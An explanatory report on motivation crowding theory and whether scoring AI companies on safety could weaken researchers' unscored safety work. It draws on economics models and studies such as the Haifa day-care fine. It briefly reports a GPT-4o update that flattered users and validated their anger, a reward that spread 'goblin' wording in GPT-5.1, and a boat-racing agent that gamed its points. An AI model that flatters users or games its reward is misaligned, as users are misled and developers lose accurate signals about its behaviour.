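# Can Metric Incentives Crowd Out Intrinsic Safety Motivation? Evidence from Other Professions and the Case of AI Companies

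## The worry and the terms it uses

Motivation crowding is the effect that an outside reward, penalty or rule has on a person's own wish to do a task well. Economists call the effect crowding out when the wish weakens and crowding in when it strengthens. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) traces the idea to two separate sources. In 1970 Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* that paying for blood would make people less willing to donate it, though he had no serious evidence. At about the same time, psychologists led by Edward Deci began laboratory experiments on whether rewards reduce people's interest in a task. Both lines of thought are hard to reconcile with the standard economic expectation that a higher price increases supply.

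Regulators and outside assessors now judge AI companies' safety practices by checklists, thresholds and grades, so the old question of whether metrics crowd out intrinsic motivation now applies to AI safety work. Suppose a researcher at such a company is reading transcripts for some other purpose and notices that the model turns evasive whenever a user mentions a deadline. None of the company's evaluations (the standard tests it runs on a model before release) covers this, and most such investigations find nothing. She spends two days on it anyway, partly because it bothers her and partly because she thinks a competent person in her job looks into such things.

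Then the company starts to judge her team on twelve scored tests, and the results go into a public rating and her performance review. Another odd transcript turns up three days before the tests are due. She may drop it for lack of time and gladly return to it a week later. That would be effort diversion, in which her attention shifts toward the scored tasks but her motivation stays the same. Or she may find a week later that she no longer much cares, because her job has become the twelve tests and the company evidently doesn't count chasing oddities. Only this loss of motivation is crowding out. People like her might also leave or never apply, which is selection. The scores might instead persuade her that management finally takes safety seriously, and she might chase the next oddity harder.

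Real researchers do the kind of work this invented one does. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that no failing test had revealed. In November 2025 users complained that the company's new model, GPT-5.1, was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to add those words to the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. This didn't look alarming, and only some months later, when the words had become more common, did the company trace them to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the company's audit. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the habit had also spread to answers given without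 that setting.

A stray goblin in a model's output is harmless, but a reward that affects behaviour its designers never meant it to shape is a more serious problem. The investigation gave OpenAI new tools for auditing its models. The company does not say why the researcher asked or whether any score influenced the team. The case is therefore an example of the kind of work at issue, but the motive behind it is unknown.

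### Motivation and incentives

Under Deci's 1971 definition, which Frey and Jegen adopt, a person is intrinsically motivated when an activity brings no apparent reward besides itself, as with doing crosswords on the train. Vansteenkiste, Lens and Deci describe extrinsic motivation as doing an activity for an outcome separable from it, such as a wage or a grade.

Professional duty doesn't fit neatly into either the intrinsic or the extrinsic category. A nurse who washes her hands when nobody is watching probably doesn't enjoy it. Psychologists tend to class her motive as extrinsic but self-directed. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, hold that extrinsic motivation ranges from outside control to true self-regulation. Economists who write on crowding out define intrinsic motivation more broadly, and Frey and Jegen count work ethic and tax morale (the willingness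 to pay taxes one might evade) as examples. The worry about AI companies concerns both interest and duty, so this report uses the economists' broader sense. Intrinsic motivation here means the willingness to do a task without a separate reward, either for its own sake or from professional norms that a person has made her own. Because this definition includes duty, experiments on whether rewards spoil the fun of a puzzle may be weak evidence about some of the motivation it covers.

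Intrinsic motives also aren't necessarily good. Frey and Jegen mention greed, envy and vengeance as motives that need no outside reward. A researcher may likewise be curious about an elegant problem that has little to do with anyone's safety, and a score that led her to drop it would do no harm.

An extrinsic incentive is a reward, penalty, score or control that someone else attaches to behaviour, such as a bonus or a rule backed by a fine. The early psychological work dealt mostly with rewards. Frey extended the crowding-out claim to regulations backed by sanctions, and without that extension it would have little relevance to regulators.

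A metric incentive is an extrinsic incentive that depends on a measured indicator, such as paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A fixed salary is also an extrinsic incentive, but it doesn't depend on a metric. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how the American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers daily on sales to existing customers, and some of them eventually opened accounts without the customers' knowledge.

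A measurement becomes a metric incentive only when something depends on the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's safety evaluations could block a model's launch, while its tests for hallucination and deception, at that time, served more to track progress. A team whose result can stop a launch is under pressure that a team tracking progress is not, even if the two tests look similar.

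### Safety culture and alignment work

Safety culture is the set of shared norms and habits by which people in an organisation look for danger, report it and act on it, even when nobody checks. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure, as an overriding priority, that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". For example, a control-room operator shows safety culture by querying a reading that is still within limits but has drifted for a week.

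The advisory group thought sound procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It regarded attitudes as intangible, to be judged by visible signs, and it offered its long appendix of questions as an aid to self-examination "rather than as a Yes/No checklist". But its list of what sustains attention to safety includes rewards and sanctions alongside "individuals' self-generated attitudes", so the group did not treat culture and incentives as opposed.

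Writers on AI have adopted the idea with few changes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows a definition from banking (the norms, attitudes and behaviours that relate to awareness and control of risk) and recommends a workplace where employees can raise concerns without fear, partly because people at AI developers may discover new safety issues by chance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is more cautious, and its central warning is against treating a safety culture as a component that managers can install. On that view, culture determines which actions seem available and legitimate to a junior employee, but people still have to take those actions themselves.

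Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) attribute the difficulty to the gap between the reward that designers write down for a system and what the people concerned value. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", because nobody can foresee every situation in which a reward will apply. If they are right, part of alignment work is looking for gaps that nobody has yet described.

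### What makes a task hard to measure

Holmström's lecture gives a simple model of a salesperson who puts effort e₁ into selling and effort e₂ into the firm's reputation. The employer sees sales exactly, so the measure is x₁ = e₁, but sees reputation only through a noisy signal, x₂ = e₂ + ε₂, where ε₂ is everything other than the salesperson's effort that moves the signal. The larger the variance of ε₂, the less the employer can infer about e₂, and at infinite variance there is in effect no measure. Customer feedback, for example, is noisy because unhappy customers complain more often than happy ones write in praise, some people just had a bad day, and the most important customers may not have time to respond. Even honest feedback is a poor guide to the value of the firm's reputation years later.

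Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect reasons from law and economics why contracts leave things out. The parties may fail to think of a circumstance, or they may think of it but be unable to describe it unambiguously. It may be impossible to observe, or one party may observe it but have no affordable way to prove it to whoever enforces the contract.

Alignment work meets all of these conditions. OpenAI's post on sycophancy shows how hard it can be to describe what is wrong with a model. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Before launch, the update had generally done well on scored tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test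 for sycophancy and went with the numbers, a decision it later called wrong. A commentary in the newsletter Interconnects points out how hard it can be to identify exactly what is off in a model, and how risky it feels to rely on a qualitative judgement.

Proving that safety work was done carefully is harder still. A researcher who searched for a problem for a week and found nothing leaves much the same record as one who hardly searched. The result that matters may also come late, because evaluators cannot verify that whatever produces safe behaviour in a test will also produce it after release, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026).

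### The argument in five premises

The worry can now take the form of an argument.

1. Much alignment work escapes every available metric.
2. People keep that work up largely out of professional motivation and shared norms.
3. Outside scoring reaches the people who do the work, and it reaches them as an incentive.
4. Incentives of this kind weaken their motivation, including for the part of the work that nobody scores.
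5. The loss exceeds what the scoring gains.

Together, these premises would mean that scoring AI companies on safety makes their systems less safe. Premises 1 to 4 without premise 5 would support a milder claim, that scoring has a hidden drawback, which a careful designer might reduce or accept. The premises could also each be only modestly true, in which case the effect might be too small to matter.

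The first premise could be tested by checking, for each known fault, whether a scored test caught it or a person found it by looking unasked. Published post-mortems such as OpenAI's two are a start, but they probably overrepresent cases that support the premise, because companies seldom write an essay about a fault that a routine test catches before launch. The work that metrics cover also changes over time. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI set about adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, so work that no metric covered in April 2025 may be well covered a year later.

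According to premise 2, motivation and norms sustain the unscored part of the work, but people may do it for other reasons. A manager may have ordered it, it may lead to publications and better jobs, or the employee may hold shares and fear a scandal. Interviews and staff surveys give some evidence of motives, but people describe their own motives favourably. The nuclear advisory group predicted that everyone who reads a description of good safety culture will reply "But this is what we do already". Better evidence would be how people behave when those other reasons are absent, for example what researchers pursue when no manager has asked and no paper will result.

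Premise 3 does not explain how scores given to companies affect the motivation of the people who work there. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives companies percentage grades, including for their risk culture. An analysis by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the legal advantage that the European Union's voluntary code of practice offers to AI developers who sign it. Neither the grades nor the legal advantage directly rewards or punishes a researcher. They become incentives for her if managers turn them into team targets, or if she reads the company's grade as a judgement on herself. Internal targets, promotion criteria and staff accounts would show whether that happens.

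Frey and Jegen sort the evidence on premise 4 into everyday observation, laboratory experiments and econometric field studies. One of their everyday cases is a perfectionist child in a violin class. After her teacher began giving gold stars for time spent practising, she lost interest in new, difficult pieces and played easy ones she already knew. The case suggests crowding out but is ambiguous, because a child who still loved hard pieces but wanted the stars would have behaved the same way while the stars lasted. A sharper test compares people with and without the incentive, assigned at random if possible, and then observes them after the incentive ends or on a task it never covered. Researchers dispute how far such tests support crowding out. The survey *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out* attributes the controversy partly to the separate histories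 of psychology and economics, whose premises are hard to reconcile.

The last premise requires weighing the loss against the gain. The gain could be large where companies would otherwise skip the tests. CSET judged in July 2025 that the safety chapter of the European code went far beyond current industry practice. The size of the loss depends on what organisations do with the concerns of motivated people. In all three cases that *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* examines, individuals raised concerns through the proper channels and the organisation overruled them through proper processes, so stronger motivation among those individuals would have changed little. The most direct evidence would be accident and incident rates before and after an industry adopted scoring, compared with those of similar firms that did not. Scores are a poor guide because they immediately reflect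 gains in scored work but don't reflect losses in unscored work.

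## Three ways a metric can reduce unmeasured work

Suppose a company that scores its safety team on metrics finds that staff look into fewer odd transcripts than a year earlier. The company can't tell from the drop alone whether effort diversion, selection or crowding out caused it, and each needs a different remedy. Lighter targets would free up time for people who still want to investigate. They would do little for a team whose most curious members have resigned, and perhaps nothing for people who have stopped caring.

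### Effort diversion

The standard account of effort diversion is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils. Opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the narrow skills on the exam. Economists had mostly modelled a worker with a single task, which leads almost automatically to the supporters' prediction, but Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a worker with several.

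In their model, an employer decides how strongly pay depends on each measured result, and the worker then divides his attention among the tasks. Chance also affects the results, so strong incentives make the worker's income risky, and the employer has to compensate him for that. In the main version of the model, a higher reward for one task also draws attention away from the others, because the worker's burden depends only on his total attention. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive should be on the measurable one. The best contract may be a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well and the worker would respond strongly to an incentive for it.

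Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. When nobody can measure the task, only the second option works. They also recommend splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest, even if the two workers are identical. An AI company following that advice would have one group run the scored tests and another, with no score, investigate unexpected results. This would stop individual workers from shifting their time from unscored to scored work, though managers could still move people and money from the unscored group to the scored one.

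### A model with motivation in it

*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) adds intrinsic motivation to a model of this kind. A worker puts effort a into things the firm can't easily measure, such as cooperating with colleagues or avoiding excessive risks, and effort b into things it can, such as sales. The firm pays a bonus at rate y for measured output. It can't pay for a, so a depends on v, the value the worker himself places on each unit of that effort.

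Bénabou and Tirole let v include fear of stigma, an executive's concern for his legacy, and the risk of personal legal liability, as well as conscience. So a new law that shielded staff from lawsuits could lower v, but that would not be crowding out in the sense used here.

With the simplest cost function in the paper, and leaving out the parts of pay that don't affect how the worker divides his effort, he chooses a and b to maximise

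va + yb − (a² + b²)/2 − γab.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the two kinds of work compete. When it is high, effort on one makes effort on the other much more costly. The worker raises each effort until a little more of it would cost him as much as it brings, which gives v = a + γb and y = b + γa. Solving the two equations gives

a = (v − γy)/(1 − γ²) and b = (y − γv)/(1 − γ²).

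The following figures are an illustration with invented numbers, taking γ = 0.5.

| Situation | y | v | Unmeasured effort a | Measured effort b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Higher bonus rate | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Higher bonus rate, weaker motivation | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Original bonus rate, weaker motivation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Raising the bonus rate from 1 to 1.4 cuts unmeasured effort from 0.67 to 0.40, although the worker cares as much as before. This drop comes entirely from diversion, so restoring the old rate would undo it. If the higher rate also weakens his motivation, v, from 1 to 0.8, unmeasured effort falls to 0.13. Returning the rate to 1 then raises effort only to 0.40, because his motivation is still 0.8. Withdrawing an incentive therefore doesn't fully restore unmeasured work if motivation stays lower.

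Unmeasured effort is 0.40 both for a fully motivated worker under a strong bonus and for a less motivated worker under the original bonus, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart from that figure alone. Measured effort doesn't help either, because it is highest, at 1.33, when unmeasured effort has nearly vanished. A manager watching the scores would think performance was better than ever.

The example assumes that the tasks compete. If γ is 0, a equals v, and for any given worker only a fall in v can lower it. Ghatak's (2026) lecture *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, which uses the same kind of model, also concludes that when tasks are independent, a motivated person does the unmeasured part whatever the bonus. The tasks may also help each other. For example, tools that a safety team builds for a scored test could make odd transcripts quicker to inspect, which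 corresponds to a negative γ. With γ = −0.5 and v = 1, raising y from 1 to 1.4 increases a from 2.00 to 2.27. So a rise or fall in unscored work after scoring begins doesn't prove that motivation has been crowded in or out.

Bénabou and Tirole keep v fixed in this model. When they write that competition for workers is "destructive of work ethics", they mean that people do less of the unrewarded work, which this report calls diversion. The fall in v from 1 to 0.8 is not part of their model, so it needs another explanation. Frey attributes such falls to people feeling controlled, while Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 and 2006 models are based on what an incentive reveals about a task or a person.

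### Selection

Average unmeasured effort can also fall when nobody's motivation or effort changes. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that half of a team has v = 1, the other half has v = 0.8, and the bonus rate is 1 throughout. The average is about 0.53. If the more motivated half resigns and the company replaces them with people like those who stayed, the average drops to 0.40.

Selection effects can be large, at least for measured work. Bénabou and Tirole cite Edward Lazear's study of the Safelite Glass Company, which switched from hourly wages to a piece rate. Productivity rose by 44%, and half of the increase came from changes in who joined and who left. The study measured only output the company could count, so it doesn't show whether people who do careful unmeasured work are more likely to leave.

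*Bonus Culture* mainly explains how competition for talented staff raises the bonus rate. Workers differ in talent, which firms can't observe when they hire. A firm that offered a large fixed salary to attract talented workers would attract everyone else too. A high bonus rate appeals more to talented workers, who produce more with the same effort, so firms pay them mostly through the bonus and keep their fixed pay low. Each firm raises the rate until less talented workers no longer gain by taking the contract meant for talented ones.

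The result overshoots what would be best for firm and worker together. Let A be the value to the firm of a unit of unmeasured effort and B the value of a unit of measured output. With the cost function above, the best rate works out at y* = B − γA, so the firm should discount the bonus by the harm it does to the other task. Competition pushes the rate for talented workers above that, to the point where

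(y − y*)²/(2(1 − γ²)) = (B − y)Δθ,

with Δθ standing for the difference in output between talented and less talented workers who make the same effort. Taking A = B = 2 and γ = 0.5, the best rate is 1. A talent gap of only 0.18 is enough to drive the rate to 1.4, the higher rate in the table (the result requires that roughly three-quarters of workers or more belong to the less talented group). Firms that compete to select talent thus end up diverting its effort.

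No firm can easily escape this alone. Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that if he didn't follow his competitors, "the people are going to leave my place". Bénabou and Tirole find that a cap on bonuses can restore the balance, provided that employers don't switch to another, less efficient way of attracting talent. They also find that the harm depends on how workers differ. If workers are equally talented but differ in motivation, competition between firms is either beneficial or neutral. For AI companies, the harm therefore depends on how far they compete through pay tied to individual measures, and on whether they are bidding for skill or for conscientiousness.

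### How pay can change the share of motivated people

Selection as described so far requires people to join or leave a firm because of how it rewards them. Besley and Ghatak (2017), in *The Evolution of Motivation*, describe a slower process in which nobody leaves because of pay. In their model, a firm employs motivated and selfish workers who join for life, so turnover comes only from death and illness. Newcomers arrive selfish, and each is mentored by a randomly chosen existing worker. A motivated mentor may pass on his motivation, and is more likely to do so the better off motivated workers are than selfish ones under the firm's pay scheme. Newcomers also pick up attitudes from the workforce at large.

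The firm, which only wants profit, drops the bonus once the share of motivated workers passes a threshold, because it can then get enough effort without it. In the simplest version of the model, motivation dies out however many workers are motivated at the start. Motivated workers in this version merely don't mind effort and care less about bonuses, so they are no better off than their selfish colleagues, and newcomers have no reason to become like them. This happens even where the firm would earn more in the long run with an entirely motivated staff.

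Besley and Ghatak mention two things that would change the outcome. Motivated people might actively enjoy the work, or new people might arrive already motivated by their parents or schools and replenish the supply of motivated workers. Professional training could plausibly do the same, which would make motivation more durable in a profession than in the model's firm.

Motivation also fares better when it is tied to something the firm does. In another version of the model, the firm can pay for a practice that motivated workers value, such as making cosmetics without testing on animals. If the share of motivated workers starts above a threshold, the practice is worth its cost to the firm, and motivation lasts. Otherwise the firm doesn't pay for it, and motivation fades away.

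*Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, an earlier draft by Besley and Ghatak (2016), extends the idea to a whole labour market. Each firm employs two people and produces output worth π only if both make an effort. Motivated workers always do, while selfish ones need a bonus equal to their cost of effort, c. If a share μ of workers is motivated, a firm that pays only a fixed wage gets its output with probability μ², the chance that both its workers are motivated. A firm that pays bonuses always gets its output but spends 2c on them. Bonuses are therefore at least as profitable as a fixed wage alone when π is at least 2c/(1 − μ²). With c = 1, that threshold is about 2.7 if half of all workers are motivated and about 5.6 if 80% are.

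In the draft's model, fewer firms use bonuses when more workers are motivated. Motivated workers then become better off relative to selfish ones, and their share grows further. Below a tipping point, the same feedback shrinks their share until no motivated workers remain. If this is roughly right, a period of heavy incentive pay could do lasting damage by pushing the share below the tipping point. But the model assumes that motivated workers dislike working for a bonus, which is close to assuming crowding out, so it can't serve as evidence that crowding out happens.

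Outside pressure can also help motivation in these models. A later version of *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak 2023) considers a regulation that forces a firm to adopt a mission its motivated workers value. The regulation lowers efficiency at first, but while it is in force the only stable outcome is a fully motivated workforce. A founder who cares about the mission has the same effect, which continues after she leaves if the motivated share of workers has passed the threshold by then. According to Ghatak, later work with Xu suggests that such a regulation could even raise the long-run profit of an impatient firm. A safety score would work this way only if it got the company to do things that its motivated staff value. These results are theoretical and don't indicate how quickly a real workforce would change.

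### Observations that separate the three

The most useful record would follow the same people over time. If the team's unscored work falls but no individual who stayed does less of it, the cause is selection. *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) separates selection from individual change for a programme meant to strengthen employees' sense of purpose. It reports that performance rose because low performers either left the firm or improved in the jobs they had. The programme was not a metric, but a company could use the same approach to separate a safety score's effect on who is on the team from its effect on how each person works.

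Comparisons of pay schemes across companies are much weaker evidence. Ghatak notes that organisations whose staff share their mission need smaller bonuses and may get more effort. Companies with high bonuses would then tend to have less motivated staff, even if the bonuses had not reduced anyone's motivation.

For people who stay, the company can test their motivation by stopping the scoring. In the worked example, unmeasured effort then recovers fully only if motivation has held. The comparison has to wait until the backlog of scored work clears. Even then, a failure to recover is not conclusive, because people may have lost the skills or contacts they needed for the unscored work.

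A company that can't stop scoring could instead give a researcher one afternoon a week that she may not spend on the scored tests or on preparing for them. This brings the situation close to γ = 0, where the tests can't divert her effort from other work. If she goes back to reading odd transcripts, her motivation was probably intact and the tests had taken up her time. If she finds other things to do, crowding out becomes a more likely explanation. Introducing the afternoon to teams at different times, in random order, would help rule out other changes at the company as the cause.

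These checks would not detect the process Besley and Ghatak describe, because no individual changes and nobody leaves because of pay. To detect it, a company would have to compare newcomers with earlier newcomers at the same stage, for example by comparing the unscored work of second-year employees before and after scoring began.

Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey as a sign of a "landslide change in culture" in finance, but its single comparison does little to establish that. In 2013 the law firm Labaton Sucharow asked finance staff in Britain and America whether they would probably trade on inside information for $10 million if they could not be arrested. Of those with less than ten years in the industry, 38% said yes, against 9% of those with more than twenty. The gap would look the same if unscrupulous people tended to leave or get caught before their twentieth year, or if people grew more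 cautious with age. The overall share saying yes had also risen by nine points in a year, which seems fast for a cultural change and may partly reflect who answered.

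## Frey's theory: incentives felt as control

The worked example assumed that motivation fell from 1 to 0.8. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey has a theory of why an incentive might cause such a fall, and when it might raise motivation instead.

Economists at first couldn't see how paying blood donors would reduce the supply of blood, as Titmuss claimed. Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow discussed his book and, according to Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, both assumed that the effect of a price adds to the effect of altruism. If so, people who would give blood for nothing still give it, and others join them for the money. Titmuss can be right only if payment changes how much people want to give. Later evidence on blood is mixed. Wollbrant, Knutsson and Martinsson, in *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour*, cite a field experiment that found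 the effect Titmuss described among women but not men, and other studies in which lotteries and ordinary incentives increased donations.

When Frey combined Titmuss's idea with Deci's, he kept the psychologists' claim that people's wishes themselves change. Frey and Jegen point out that "crowding out" has a different meaning in public economics, where subsidies crowd out private donations because donors' circumstances change but their wishes do not.

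### The model

Frey and Jegen describe a principal, such as an employer, who intervenes with a reward or command of strength E, and an agent who chooses a level of performance P. The agent gets a benefit B(P, E) and bears a cost C(P, E). Both grow with performance, but each further unit of performance adds less benefit (B_PP < 0) and more cost (C_PP > 0) than the last. The subscripts stand for rates of change, so B_P is the extra benefit from performing slightly better, and B_PE is the change in that extra benefit as the intervention gets stronger.

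The agent improves until the extra benefit equals the extra cost, B_P = C_P. Call that level of performance P*. When the principal strengthens the intervention, P* has to move so that the two sides stay equal. Differentiating both with respect to E gives

B_PE + B_PP · dP*/dE = C_PE + C_PP · dP*/dE,

and therefore

dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE)/(C_PP − B_PP).

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines whether performance rises or falls. C_PE is the price effect. A reward or a threat makes performing cheaper relative to shirking, so C_PE is negative, and subtracting it raises performance. Standard economics treats motivation as fixed or absent, which means setting B_PE to zero. Frey lets B_PE vary. If the intervention weakens the agent's own reasons for doing more, B_PE is negative and counteracts the price effect. If it is also larger than C_PE in absolute value,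 a stronger incentive produces worse performance.

As an invented example, let the extra benefit be 10 − kE − P and the extra cost 2 + P − E, where k is the damage each unit of intervention does to motivation. Setting them equal gives P* = 4 + (1 − k)E/2, so performance is 4 when there is no intervention (E = 0). The last column of the table is for another task to which the same change in motivation spreads. That task earns no reward, so its extra cost is 2 + P.

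| Damage to motivation, k | Rewarded task at E = 2 | Unrewarded task at E = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (motivation grows) | 6 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

The principal sees the rewarded task get worse only when k = 2. When k = 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, the damage appears only in the unrewarded task. However, the last column depends on the loss of motivation spreading between tasks, and Frey and Jegen's model has a single task. They suggest that it can spread, based on an everyday impression rather than a test: children whose parents pay them to mow the lawn won't mow it again for nothing, and may become unwilling to do other chores unpaid.

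Frey and Jegen also assume that intrinsic motivation can run out, after which a stronger incentive has only its price effect. Suppose k is 2 until E reaches 2, when performance has fallen from 4 to 3, and the damage then stops. Performance rises from there but doesn't return to 4 until E reaches 4, so in this example only an incentive larger than 4 is better than none.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) summarise an experiment in which they paid everyone 60 Israeli shekels to take part and then set 50 questions from an IQ test. Participants promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those who heard nothing about extra money. According to Frey and Jegen, only the groups offered considerable extra pay did as well as those offered none.

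### Control and support

The equation doesn't specify when an incentive damages motivation. Frey and Jegen attribute the damage to two psychological processes. The first is a loss of self-determination. If an engineer checks every weld because she wants to, and her employer then makes her sign a form for each check, she has more reasons to check than she needs and may come to feel that she does it because of the form. The second is a loss of self-esteem. She may take the form to mean that nobody believed she was checking, and she can no longer show that she checks unprompted.

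Frey therefore argues that an intervention crowds out motivation when people perceive it as controlling, and crowds it in when they perceive it as supportive. Frey and Jegen illustrate support with a patient who kept forgetting her blood pressure pills. Her doctor's reminders and warnings had no effect, and neither did several trips to the emergency room. She began taking the pills after a new doctor asked her what time of day would suit her best.

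The condition depends on how people perceive an intervention, so it is easy to apply after the fact. If effort fell, a researcher can say that people must have felt controlled, and if it rose, that they felt supported. Testing the condition requires asking people how the intervention felt or specifying beforehand which interventions should feel controlling.

Frey and Jegen don't always hold themselves to that. In 1999 the economist Canice Prendergast wrote that there was little conclusive evidence for crowding out, particularly in workplaces. They replied that successful firms probably learn to use incentives supportively, so the effect shouldn't be expected there. That may be true, but then finding no effect in a successful firm doesn't count against the theory. Frey later applied the theory to workplaces anyway in *Policy consequences of pay-for-performance and crowding-out*, arguing that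 pay tied to performance targets leads to undesired performance under identifiable conditions.

### Money for a civic duty

In spring 1993 Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss region where the authorities might build a nuclear waste repository. When they asked residents whether they would permit it in their own community, 50.8% agreed, 44.9% were opposed and the rest didn't care where it went. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs a year. These were large sums, since respondents' median household income was 5,250 francs a month. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, and the amount made no significant difference. In a second survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

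The same 305 people answered both questions in the first survey, so the drop doesn't come from comparing different people. But the offer was hypothetical, so respondents could look principled by refusing it without giving up any money.

Respondents may also have taken the offer as a sign of danger, since governments don't usually pay people to live near something harmless. Those who reasoned this way could have kept all their civic spirit and only raised their estimate of the risk. Bénabou and Tirole model inferences of this kind. Larger sums did no better, which also fits this explanation, because a larger sum pays more but may also suggest more danger. That result fits less well with the idea that people were holding out for a better price.

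Calling the offer controlling is also odd, since people were as free to refuse with the money as without it. Frey and Jegen's other channel seems to fit better, because compensation takes away people's chance to show that they would accept the burden out of duty.

A Pennsylvania study by Oberholzer-Gee and Howard Kunreuther offers weaker support. They surveyed 509 township supervisors about hosting a radioactive waste site and asked how tripling the payment would affect their answers. The larger offer reduced supervisors' willingness by 11 percentage points, but only after the researchers controlled for the extra public support that supervisors expected the money to bring. With that support included, the overall effect may have been a smaller drop or even an increase.

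Frey and Goette studied actual behaviour, using Swiss data on volunteers. Receiving any payment was associated with about four hours less volunteer work, while larger payments were associated with more work than smaller ones. At the median payment, volunteers worked less than they would have unpaid. This matches the dip in Frey and Jegen's diagram. Frey and Goette report that the pattern isn't explained by organisations paying in response to how much people volunteer, or by differences between types of organisation. But the payments weren't randomly assigned, so the pattern might reflect selection, for example if people with little time to spare are the ones who look for voluntary posts that pay.

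### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini did assign their incentive at random. From January to June 1998 they recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, each with about 34 children. After four weeks, six of the centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17. The table averages Gneezy and Rustichini's figures for each centre.

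| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Frey and Jegen conclude that the fine crowded out the parents' motivation for good. Gneezy and Rustichini are more careful and give two main explanations. In one, the contract didn't mention late pick-ups, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as excluding the child. From the fine, they learned that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and they still knew this after it ended. If that is what happened, the parents were selfish from the start, and the fine changed their beliefs about the penalty rather than crowding out intrinsic motivation.

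The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, and now saw it as a service they could buy. This involves a loss of motivation, but doesn't easily account for why lateness didn't fall after the fine was removed. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They say their data can't refute either explanation. Neither has much to do with feeling controlled, since parents who thought they were buying extra time may well have felt freer than before.

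In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*, the game theorist Rubinstein (2005) doubted that the study had gone as described. Econlib quotes him complaining that nobody had tried to control the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and that he couldn't get permission to talk to the teachers.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. They recorded every family separately, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness again rose in the six centres with the fine, and this time it rose significantly further once the fine ended. The same team ran both studies, so this is not an independent replication, but it answers part of Rubinstein's complaint.

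The family records show a larger increase among families that had already often been late. If the fine mainly destroyed consideration for the teachers, one might have expected a larger change among the punctual parents, who presumably had more of it. But habitual latecomers also had the most use for extra time, so removing whatever had held them back, whether guilt or fear, would have changed their behavior more.

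In online survey experiments from 2020, respondents who read a description of a day-care centre said they would be late less often if it charged a fine, and went back to their original answers once the fine was removed. These answers are hypothetical, so they can't overturn what parents in Haifa did. But anyone who sets them aside for being hypothetical should be equally wary of the Swiss waste survey.

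### Whether larger incentives reverse the effect

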